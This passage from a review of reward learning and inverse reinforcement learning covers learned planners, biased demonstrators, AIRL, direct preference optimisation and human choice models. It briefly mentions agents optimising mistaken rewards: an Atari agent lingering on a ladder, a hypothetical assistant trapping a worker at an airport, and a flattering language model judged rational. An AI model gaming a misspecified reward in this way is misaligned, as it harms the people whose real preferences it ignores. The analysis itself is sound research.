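| Assume optimality | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann-rationality | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Learn both together, optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| Learn both together, no optimal start | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner | 96 | 48 | 71.9 |

Under either assumption, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a fixed one, but much of the gain came from handling noise. When the demonstrators had no noise, assuming they were optimal worked as well as learning, even though five of the six were biased. The learner that started by assuming optimality and had no known rewards seems to have learned mainly how noisy each demonstrator was.

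The two noisy hyperbolic discounters provide the clearest sign of a learner correcting for a bias. The learner with some known rewards scored 98.5% and 98.8% on them, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the learner that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Without known rewards, joint learning did no better than the Boltzmann assumption. On the noisy overconfident demonstrator, however, the learner with known rewards scored 79.2%, below the 84.1% achieved by assuming Boltzmann-rationality.

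### Good predictions from a useless reward

Without the optimal start, joint learning recovered 2.6% of the attainable reward. Shah explained to Filan that positive and negative rewards were roughly balanced in these grids, so optimising a random reward function would earn about zero on average. The score was the same for each of the 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour the learner had seen.

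Yet the learner without the optimal start predicted behaviour best. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, left the rewards in place, and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrators' actions. For the optimal demonstrator, this learner was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the learner with the optimal start. It was also the most accurate for the other 11 demonstrators.

This result illustrates the impossibility theorem. Training measures only how well the planner and the reward function together match the behaviour, so the planner can make up for errors in the reward function. Those errors show up only when someone uses the reward function with a different planner, as the researchers did to compute the scores. Anyone choosing among these learners by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the worthless reward function.

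Starting from an optimal planner avoids this, but it is a crude way to express the assumption that people are nearly rational. How far the planner can drift depends on how long training lasts and how large its steps are. Filan suggested penalising the planner for moving away from optimality, and Shah agreed that this would probably be easier to control.

### The cost of an approximate planner

According to the paper's abstract, the benefit of learning biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. The evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator, on which an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learner with known rewards scored 86.9%. Joint learning scored 86.2% according to the paper's text but 88.5% according to its appendix. The lower figure matches the score of a variant that adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn, so the text may quote the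 wrong column. Whichever figure is used, the approximation lowered the score by 10 to 12 points.

Averaged across all the demonstrators, learning with known rewards gained 10 points over assuming Boltzmann-rationality and 22 over assuming optimality. Those gains are at least comparable to the loss. The exact planner averaged only 71.9%, below both learning methods. For demonstrators without noise, however, the exact planner did much better, and learning gained nothing over assuming optimality. The abstract's claim therefore holds for those demonstrators but not for noisy ones.

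The exact planner seems to have failed because it assumed the wrong amount of noise. It scored 8.7% on the unbiased Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, almost the same as the 8.5% for the network that assumed optimality. An exact planner with the right amount of noise would be a stronger baseline, but the paper does not report one. Shah acknowledged in the interview that a researcher who assumed Boltzmann-rationality would not need the network and would do better than the figure in the table.

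### Knowing the bias, and getting it wrong

Chan and colleagues calculated the exact probability of each possible reward function, without neural planners, to find out how much an accurate model of a bias could help. They used random environments with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions, and created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, such as the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

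When the learner knew the demonstrator's bias, irrational behaviour was often more informative than perfect planning. At some strength, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses improved the inference. In another test, a simulated driver had to merge between two cars, and the learner had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and so revealed less than 1% of the information needed to tell them apart. A driver who planned only three steps ahead revealed about half of that information, because this driver tried to overtake by leaving the road when the reward function gave enough weight to speed.

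The benefit depends on how the learner models the demonstrators. When it treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. A learner that assumed the right type of bias often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality, even when it got the strength of the bias wrong.

If researchers don't know the type of bias, they can at least estimate how noisy a person's choices are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied how misjudging this noise affects reward learning. Their rationality level is the inverse of the temperature, so zero means random choice and higher levels mean fewer mistakes. They compared a default level of 1 with a level estimated from tasks where the learner already knew the reward. The estimate helped most when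 demonstrators were very noisy, and overestimating rationality harmed reward learning more than underestimating it.

The gym example shows why. Suppose walking is worth 1 more than resting, but the learner also considers it possible that it is worth 1 less. If the person rests once by mistake, the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis are multiplied by e (about 2.7) when the learner assumes a rationality level of 1, and by e⁵ (about 148) when it assumes a level of 5. Assuming too low a level therefore slows learning, but assuming too high a level can make the learner almost certain of the wrong answer after a single mistake.

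This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong temperature only changes the scale of the rewards, because their result assumes unlimited data. Ghosal and colleagues gave the learner only five observations at a time and a fixed list of 1,000 reward functions to choose from.

The researchers also tested seven people, who moved through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. They told the participants which reward function to pursue, so they knew what the learner should infer. Estimating each person's rationality level improved the learner's inferences from movements but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study was small and relied on people adopting the rewards they were given.

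### A limit on mistakes instead of a model

An observer may know roughly how well people perform without knowing what mistakes they make. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how much value each demonstrator could be losing, and kept every reward function under which all the demonstrators stayed within their limits. A small enough limit excludes the contrary planner, which always picks the worst option. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible reward functions but never enlarge it.

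Kim and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator understood only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to the combined record, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. Most demonstrators ignored any given portal, so fitting one reward to all their behaviour made ignoring it look like a preference.

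A constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure because it makes every policy optimal. To guard against this, the method chooses, from the remaining rewards, the one that best separates the demonstrators from a poor policy.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic examples from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools correctly. They used a stricter measure, which was how often the learned model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one. A constant reward scores 0.5 on this test. Their method scored 0.752 with all five demonstrators, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323.

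Neither test shows how to choose the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when nobody knows how good the demonstrators are, but acknowledge that this is a heuristic.

### Mistakes that no reward can imitate

A learner can detect a planning error from behaviour alone only if no plausible reward would lead a rational agent to act the same way. Ghosal and colleagues compared biased behaviour with the noisily optimal behaviour that a large sample of other reward functions would produce. Some of these rewards closely reproduced short-sighted behaviour, but none came close to reproducing the behaviour of a demonstrator who greatly overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

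*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case with a simulated driver who has limited attention. At the start of each trip, the driver notices some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others did not exist. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone and −100 for hitting a parked car. A car that drives onto ice slips left or right 40% of the time. The driver in this test tended to overlook ice but noticed cones.

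The researchers then tried to explain 100 of this driver's trips without mentioning attention. They gave an inverse reinforcement learning method the true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate one for ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount factor and two kinds of noise. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

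A simpler example shows how overlooking ice can lead to different behaviour from liking it. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver can cross an icy patch or take a detour that lowers reward by 2. At one patch, slipping is harmless. Another has cones on both sides, so slipping lowers expected reward by 0.4 × 10 = 4. A driver who doesn't notice the ice sees the same choice at both patches and crosses each 88% of the time. A driver who notices the ice and enjoys it, with a bonus of 2, crosses the harmless patch 98% of the time and the dangerous one 50% of the time. No bonus would make this second driver's two rates equal, because the value of crossing always differs by 4 between the patches.

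If the reward for ice has to be the same wherever the ice is, behaviour can show that the driver is not planning with an accurate picture of the road. This helps separate the driver's desires from their mistakes.

The conclusion depends on that restriction. If each patch could have its own bonus, 0 for the harmless one and 4 for the dangerous one, the driver who enjoys ice would match the inattentive driver exactly. But that driver would have to like ice more where it is more dangerous, by just enough to cancel the danger. Banerjee and colleagues tested a sensible but limited family of reward functions and showed that none of them fits.

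Banerjee and colleagues used 1,000 simulated drivers to test whether their attention model could identify which planning mistakes a driver makes. It recovered tendencies to overlook ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars, because the penalty for a crash is so large that most drivers attend to parked cars whatever their habits. The model also recovered attention habits in a more realistic simulator built from recorded traffic scenes, using about 12 minutes of driving from each simulated driver. In all these tests the researchers gave the model the true reward function, and they left inferring rewards and attention together for future work.

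## Learners with and without a separate reward component

Most of the simulated learners in the previous section had a reward function separate from the planner, but many practical systems do not separate the two. If a separate reward function adds something a policy lacks, a learner with one should do better than a similar end-to-end learner when conditions change. Researchers have compared the two kinds of learner in simulated robots, language models and household assistants.

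### Copying an expert without keeping a reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a machine should infer a reward function if its only task is to act like an expert. Inferring one is slow, because many algorithms solve a full planning problem each time they adjust the reward. Once the reward function is finished, the machine still has to work out how to act.

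"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proves that the reward is only an intermediate step in imitating an expert. If an algorithm infers a maximum-entropy reward function with no restriction on its form, then trains a policy on it, that policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. During training, the reward rises for actions that the learner takes less often than the expert and falls for those it takes more often, until the frequencies match.

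Their own method, GAIL, matches the frequencies directly, using two neural networks. A discriminator estimates whether a given state and action came from the expert or from the learner, and a policy shifts towards actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The discriminator therefore acts as a temporary reward. But Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if training succeeds completely, the discriminator gives every state and action a 50% chance of having come from the expert, so it contains no information about what the expert wanted.

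Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert at controlling a humanoid figure, where behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. A learner can therefore imitate an expert very well in familiar conditions without keeping a reward function.

### Splitting off the shaping

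Fu and colleagues wanted a reward function that would still work after the dynamics changed. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), also trains a policy against a discriminator, but it builds the policy into the discriminator's formula:

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s))

Here D is the estimated probability that the action came from the expert, and f is a learned function. When the learner matches the expert, D is one-half everywhere, so exp f must equal π(a|s). Then f is log π(a|s), the log-policy reward from the film example, which only restates the old policy.

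Fu and colleagues therefore split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is kept as the learned reward, and the other two terms, which are potential shaping, are discarded after training. Since g depends only on the state, it can't represent how an action's value depends on where it leads, so h must represent this instead. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, then g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

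The proof also requires every state in the environment to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If g contained unwanted shaping, the shaping would have to add the same amount to every action in a state, because g can't vary with the action. All the states those actions lead to would then need the same potential. Since every state is linked, the potential would be the same everywhere, and the shaping would reduce to a constant.

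The gym example breaks two of these conditions. Walking has its own reward of −1, which a function of state alone cannot represent. No action leads back home, so home is not linked to the gym or the sofa.

### A damaged robot

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward. After they changed the transitions, a policy trained on that reward was optimal, while a policy trained on a reward that could also depend on actions did only slightly better than random.

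A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that had learned to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs, so the ant had to find a different way to move.

| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
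| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's original policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl forwards on its hind legs. Its score was 41% of that of an ant trained on the true reward, while the other methods failed to move the ant forwards.

The comparison with GAIL is uneven because the new policies were trained with the damaged body and GAIL's policy was not. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is fairer. In a maze where a wall was moved between training and testing, both versions had a separate reward function and trained a new policy on it. Only the state-only version consistently reached the goal. The other had learned to reward the old route, which the wall now blocked. The improvement therefore came from assuming that the reward depended only on the state, not just from having a separate reward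 component.

That assumption was not sufficient either. GAN-GCL, which evaluates whole paths instead of single steps, scored badly even with a state-only reward, but it had also performed poorly on most tasks where conditions didn't change. The assumption can also lower performance when conditions stay the same. On a task with a running robot called a half-cheetah, the unrestricted version of AIRL scored 1,840, close to the expert's 1,811, while the state-only version scored 892, possibly because a state-only reward can't account for the effort an action requires.

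### A reward written as a ratio of policies

Developers often train language models using people's comparisons of answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version, called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to leave out the reward model.

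Let x be a prompt, y an answer, r(x, y) its reward and τ the strength of the penalty, which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Boltzmann-rational choice, except that it starts from the reference model's habits instead of treating all answers alike. Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

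r(x, y) = τ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + τ log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human comparisons, assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), which cancels in the difference. Developers can therefore replace the reward with the log ratio and train the language model directly, so that differences between log ratios predict people's choices.

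For example, suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, which means A's reward is 1 higher. The reference model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with 0.8, and τ is 0.5. The best policy gives A 65% of the time. Its log ratios, multiplied by τ, are 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B, which differ by 1, the same as the rewards. Anyone with both the trained model and the reference model can recover this difference, although neither model has a component that stores it.

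### What remains ambiguous

The comparisons would be the same whether the true rewards were 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the log ratio can represent every class of equivalent functions, so a learner without a separate reward model can still represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. However, because the difference for each prompt is unknown, the rewards can't be used to compare answers to different prompts.

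The ambiguity is larger if we want a reward for each step of an answer. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and *From r to Q* (2024) treats each token as an action. A token's implicit reward is then its advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state, and this reward is determined only up to potential shaping.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that a policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, provided it never gives an answer the reference model rules out. A language model that had learned to flatter people would therefore count as perfectly rational by this measure. As with the stored log-frequencies in the film example, calculating the reward from the policy can't show whether the policy is mistaken.

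### Reward models on new inputs

The two methods are equivalent in what they can represent, but they may still learn different things from limited data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model adds one linear layer to a language model, which turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. An implicit reward model uses the log ratio. The researchers trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same data and loss function, and tested how often each ranked the preferred answer higher.

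Explicit models, which have a separate reward component, usually did better when the test answers resembled the training data or when the researchers had paraphrased or translated the answers. But the implicit models did as well or better when the test moved to new subjects, mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how training on one answer affects others. An explicit model assigns similar rewards to answers with similar internal representations, so training on one answer also changes the reward it assigns to a paraphrase. Training an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens, which may leave the reward for a paraphrase with different tokens unchanged or even lower it.

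They also tested another explanation. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had noted that the quality of an implicit reward depends on how well the language model generates text. Implicit models might therefore do badly at tasks where recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

In the test, a model had to tell whether a route through a network visited every point once and returned to the start. On new networks, explicit models were right 98.0% of the time and implicit models 99.3%, yet the implicit models could not produce any correct routes. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model's, not on how high it is. Suppose the reference model finds a correct route once in a billion attempts. With τ at 0.5, a model can give correct routes a reward 1 higher than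 incorrect ones while finding them at most e² ≈ 7.4 times in a billion attempts.

*RMGAP* (2026) tested released reward models on a wide range of people's preferences. A model trained by direct preference optimisation scored 55.4, while four explicit reward models scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The five models also differed in other ways, so this gap is weaker evidence than the matched comparison.

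### Finding a reward inside a network

In an explicit reward model, the reward component is easy to find but small. It is a list of weights applied to the network's internal representation. The rest of the network computes that representation, including the features that distinguish good answers from bad ones.

A network trained end to end might also form an internal component that works as a reward, without anyone designing it. Internal activity that rises with the reward would be weak evidence of this, because it could instead represent the network's next action. A stronger test would be to change the component and check whether behaviour changes as it would under a different reward.

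In the gym example, doubling the gym's reward should raise the chance of walking from 73% to 95% when the gym is open and leave it at 27% when the gym is closed. If the chance rose in both cases, the component would more likely represent a habit of walking. Even a component that passed this test might affect other things, as the interpretability features described earlier often did.

### Mistaking means for ends

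A separate reward component can also do harm if it stores the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

The common method of learning rewards shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes they prefer the clip with more reward. But people may also consider where a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the final state to the rewards in the clip. They prove that if people choose this way, the common method can learn the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. This happens with unlimited data when people compare single steps from the same starting point and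 the comparisons connect all the states.

This can be disastrous, even though the machine would earn reward for reaching states that people are glad to reach. Marklund and colleagues show this using an environment with three states. The same structure applies to a worker who waits 100 days, on average, for leave, spends one unpleasant day travelling (a reward of −1), has one day of holiday (a reward of 20) and returns to work (0). Each cycle brings a total reward of 19 in an average of 102 days, or about 0.19 per day.

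The value of a travelling day is about 18.6 higher than that of a working day because the holiday comes next. If a learned reward is 10% value and 90% true reward, it assigns a travelling day about +1, whereas the true reward is −1. Under the learned reward, completing each trip earns about 0.21 per day, while staying at the airport forever earns about 1 per day. A machine that maximises the learned reward therefore keeps the worker at the airport, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward.

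Potential shaping doesn't cause this problem, because the values it adds cancel out. In this example, the worker would gain nothing by staying at the airport. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that using the exact advantage as a reward also preserves the best policies, but that approximations of it led to poor behaviour in experiments.

Confusing reward and value is most dangerous when rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unpleasant but promising state is easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion can be disastrous, but their proof covers only their three-state environment. They also acknowledge that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings.

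When a learned reward is wrong, a planner that maximises it can do worse than an end-to-end learner that only imitates. An example is a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. A policy that copied a competent player would presumably have gone on to the key.

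### Stating a preference before planning

A learner can also store a person's preference as a sentence. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes. An AI model saw three demonstrations of someone doing household tasks, then received a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a different room. It had to infer an unstated preference, such as washing fruit before cutting it.

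In one condition, the model planned directly from the demonstrations. In another, it first wrote the preference down as a sentence and then planned from that sentence. In a third, the researchers gave it the correct preference. Error was the number of changes needed to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Correct plans averaged about 16 steps for preferences about where things go and 36 for preferences about the order of tasks.

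| Model | End to end | States the preference first | Given the correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (written records) | 14.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | 16.6 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (written records) | 23.3 | 17.6 | 13.6 |
| EILEV (video) | 23.0 | 23.0 | 18.9 |

Stating the preference roughly halved the error for the strongest models but did nothing for EILEV. To find out why it helped, Xu and colleagues also asked models to work out the preference without writing it down. This improved results substantially, and writing the preference down added a smaller improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from prompting the model to think about what the person wanted, rather than from passing a separate statement to the planner.

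Xu and colleagues also argue that a stated preference carries over better to new rooms because the sentence leaves out irrelevant visual details. Their evidence is that models given written records lost less accuracy in new rooms than models given video. For preferences about order, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 87% to 78%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 68% to 52%. But both models stated preferences in both kinds of room, so the comparison shows that written input helps but doesn't test whether stating the preference helps.

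The stated preferences are also closer to parts of a policy than to a utility function. "Wash fruit before cutting it" describes what the person does, but not whether they care about dirt, pesticides or a clean knife, or how much trouble washing is worth to them. If the tap stopped working, the assistant couldn't tell from this preference whether to wipe the apple, peel it or leave it alone.

### Adding an explicit calculation

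Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, used a language model for only part of the inference. The model generates hypotheses about what a person might want and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. A separate calculation then applies Bayes' rule.

In the first test, a person can see from the start that a Chinese restaurant is open. They walk past an open Mexican restaurant, see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, and go back to eat Chinese food. The sensible inference is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second. The combined method gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when prompted to reason through the same steps in a single answer. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back,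 the combined method gave the same explanation a probability of 0.3%.

The researchers also compared the methods with an exact Bayesian model across ten routes. With GPT-4o, the combined method's conclusions correlated at 0.94 with the exact model's, while none of the language models produced a significant correlation when asked directly or told to think step by step. Doing the final calculation outside the language model tended to help weaker models more and made no difference for GPT-4o. The benefit seems to come partly from avoiding arithmetic mistakes, so it may be smaller for the much stronger models available now.

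On a benchmark of 300 scenes in which someone searches an apartment, the combined method with GPT-4 identified the person's goal 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. The gain was largest, from 2.7% to 80.4%, on questions where the person had updated their beliefs during the search. The combined method scored 46.6% on questions where the person had a false belief, compared with 68.0% for another system that combined a language model with inverse planning.

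The restaurant test also depends on an assumed planner. The exact model assumes that people think each unseen restaurant has a 95% chance of being open and that they choose a random room only 1% of the time. A person who likes Japanese food best will therefore head for that restaurant with probability of about 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, while someone who prefers the Chinese restaurant will do so at most 1% of the time. A single step towards the Japanese restaurant multiplies the odds in favour of Japanese food by at least 94. If the person just enjoys a walk before lunch, the same calculation will assign high probability to the wrong favourite restaurant.

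## Utilities fitted to choices in experiments

Researchers studying real people have no true utility function to compare with the one they infer. They can still fit a utility function to some of a person's choices and test whether it predicts other choices better than a model without one. As Steinhardt warned, a utility function can predict well and still be wrong about what the person wants. How much this test shows therefore depends on how different the new choices are from the ones used for fitting.

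### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) describes what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Participants chose between two gambles, such as $10 for certain and a coin toss that pays $25 or nothing, and received a payment based on one of their choices. According to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), the dataset contains over 1 million decisions. Peterson and colleagues analysed 9,831 pairs of gambles, fitting each model to about 9,000 of them and testing it on the rest.

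Each model predicts what share of people will choose each gamble. In the strictest one, the value of a gamble is its expected utility, Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ, where xᵢ is a payoff and pᵢ its probability. The model treats people as Boltzmann-rational and estimates how noisy their choices are. A neural network learns the utility curve u, so the researchers don't have to guess its formula. The learned curve had the familiar features that each extra dollar added less utility and losses counted differently from gains.

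The other models drop restrictions one at a time. Under prospect theory, people also distort probabilities. A "value-based" network can compute a gamble's value in any way, but only from that gamble's own payoffs and probabilities. A "context-dependent" network takes both gambles as input and doesn't have to assign a value to either. Peterson and colleagues' final model, the mixture of theories, blends two utility curves and two ways of distorting probabilities, in proportions that depend on both gambles.

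The table gives Peterson and colleagues' figures for how often three of these models and the mixture predicted the majority's choice. Seror (2026) refitted the models in *A Random Rule Model* and reported the errors, which are the average squared difference between the predicted and observed shares.

| Model | Majority choice predicted | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% | 0.0222 |
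| Prospect theory | 82.3% | 0.0206 |
| Value-based | – | 0.0192 |
| Context-dependent | 84.8% | 0.0134 |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% | 0.0114 |

An error of 0.0222 means the prediction typically misses the observed share by about 15 percentage points, and an error of 0.0114 means a typical miss of about 11 points.

### Does the best model leave room for a stable utility?

If each gamble had a fixed value, the log-odds of people's choices would add up. Suppose 73% of people choose gamble A over B, and 73% choose B over C. Both choices have log-odds of about 1, so the log-odds of choosing A over C should be about 2, which means 88% should choose A. The context-dependent network doesn't have to follow this rule, and can even predict that most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dropping the rule lowered the error by about 0.006, twice as much as the earlier relaxations put together.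 Much of the improvement came from letting the utility of a payoff depend on the payoffs in the other gamble.

A single utility function therefore predicts these choices less well than one that shifts with the alternatives. Individuals may still have stable preferences, because the models predict the combined choices of many people. Suppose a third of people rank three gambles A over B over C, a third rank them B over C over A, and a third rank them C over A over B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, although each person's ranking is consistent.

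Peterson and colleagues partly address this problem. They found similar results for individual participants in a second dataset of 1,000 problems. They also adjusted the mixture model to each person, and it predicted that person's choices slightly better than prospect theory did, with an error of 0.058 compared with 0.063.

Even someone whose choices depend on the alternatives might have only one utility function. Peterson and colleagues' mixture model has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predict which curve the model will use. People may mind losses more in some problems than in others, or they may always mind them equally but sometimes focus more on what they could lose. The model is built on the hypothesis that people use different strategies for different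 problems, which would mean that the planner changes rather than the utility function.

### Careless choosers

Some of what these models learned reflects how the researchers collected the data. Peterson and colleagues recruited participants online. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared these online data with the choices of 446 people in laboratory experiments. A network trained on the laboratory data had an error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems and 0.0277 on online ones. A network trained on the online data had an error of 0.0130 on new online problems and 0.0194 on laboratory ones.

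Laboratory and online participants differed clearly when one gamble was plainly better, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. In 95% of such problems, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were choosing more carelessly than the laboratory participants. They added two kinds of noise to the network trained on laboratory data and estimated the size of each from the online choices. In the best fit, 27.6% of online participants guessed and the rest chose less decisively, with log-odds 0.62 times as large. For example, if 95% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, this model predicts that 76% of online participants will. Adding the noise reduced the error on online problems from 0.0277 to 0.0153.

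An analyst with only the online data could have mistaken this carelessness for weaker preferences. The laboratory data help separate the two, but only if both groups have the same preferences.

### Rules in place of utilities

Seror's model goes further and has no utility function. People switch among twelve simple rules, such as choosing the gamble whose worst, best or most likely payoff is higher. Two of the rules are to always choose the left option and to always choose the right one, whatever the gambles are. A formula with 143 adjustable parameters weights the rules using features of the gambles, such as their expected value and spread.

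Suppose someone has to choose between $10 for certain and a coin toss for $25. If the model puts 40% of its weight on rules that favour the certain payment and 60% on rules that favour the toss, it predicts that 60% of people will choose the toss. A Boltzmann-rational model makes the same prediction if the toss has 0.41 more utility than the certain payment.

Across all the problems, the error was 0.0117 for the rules and 0.0114 for the mixture of theories. The rules did better than the mixture with less training data. Seror also reports that the rules transferred well to an independent dataset, on which the mixture did much worse.

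A model without utilities can predict almost as well as the best model with them, so the success of the utility model is not good evidence that people compute utilities. The results also do not show that people follow these particular rules. The two rules that ignore the gambles received 54% of the weight, and Seror acknowledges that some of this weight may just absorb prediction errors. A standard machine learning method with neither utilities nor named rules had an error of 0.0096, lower than that of both models.

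The difference matters to an adviser because someone who turns down the coin toss after comparing only the worst payoffs might change their mind after looking at the rest, while someone who would hate to win nothing is getting what they want.

### Which difference mattered?

Gambles are unusually easy to describe. Two films or universities can differ in thousands of ways, and a choice between them doesn't reveal which differences mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably liked the small classes, but the choice also fits a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet. The paper's system represents each option by 4,096 numbers, so countless utility functions would fit a few dozen choices perfectly.

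To narrow these down, they had a language model list reasons for choosing each option and group the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas and "emotional depth" for films. They then allowed only utility functions that were weighted sums of these dimensions. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these functions predicted new choices better than functions based on random dimensions.

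Letting participants correct the system's conclusions about why they had chosen an option improved the predictions further. These corrections provide information that the choices don't contain, although people can be wrong about their own reasons.

### Centaur: predicting people without a utility function

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what participants in psychology experiments will do. They fine-tuned an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on text descriptions of 160 experiments, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. Centaur learns end to end and has no component for what a participant wants.

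Psychologists designed the specialised models in the table for particular kinds of experiment. Many of them, such as prospect theory, contain explicit values. Each figure is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the participant's actual response, calculated from the scores that Binz and colleagues report.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
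| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also beat them when the researchers changed a story about spaceships into one about magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a game of repeated choices with uncertain rewards. In the three-option game, the specialised model scored only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing.

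The logical reasoning result is less impressive than it appears. The questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers, so if the experiment kept that format, giving every answer the same probability would score 20%.

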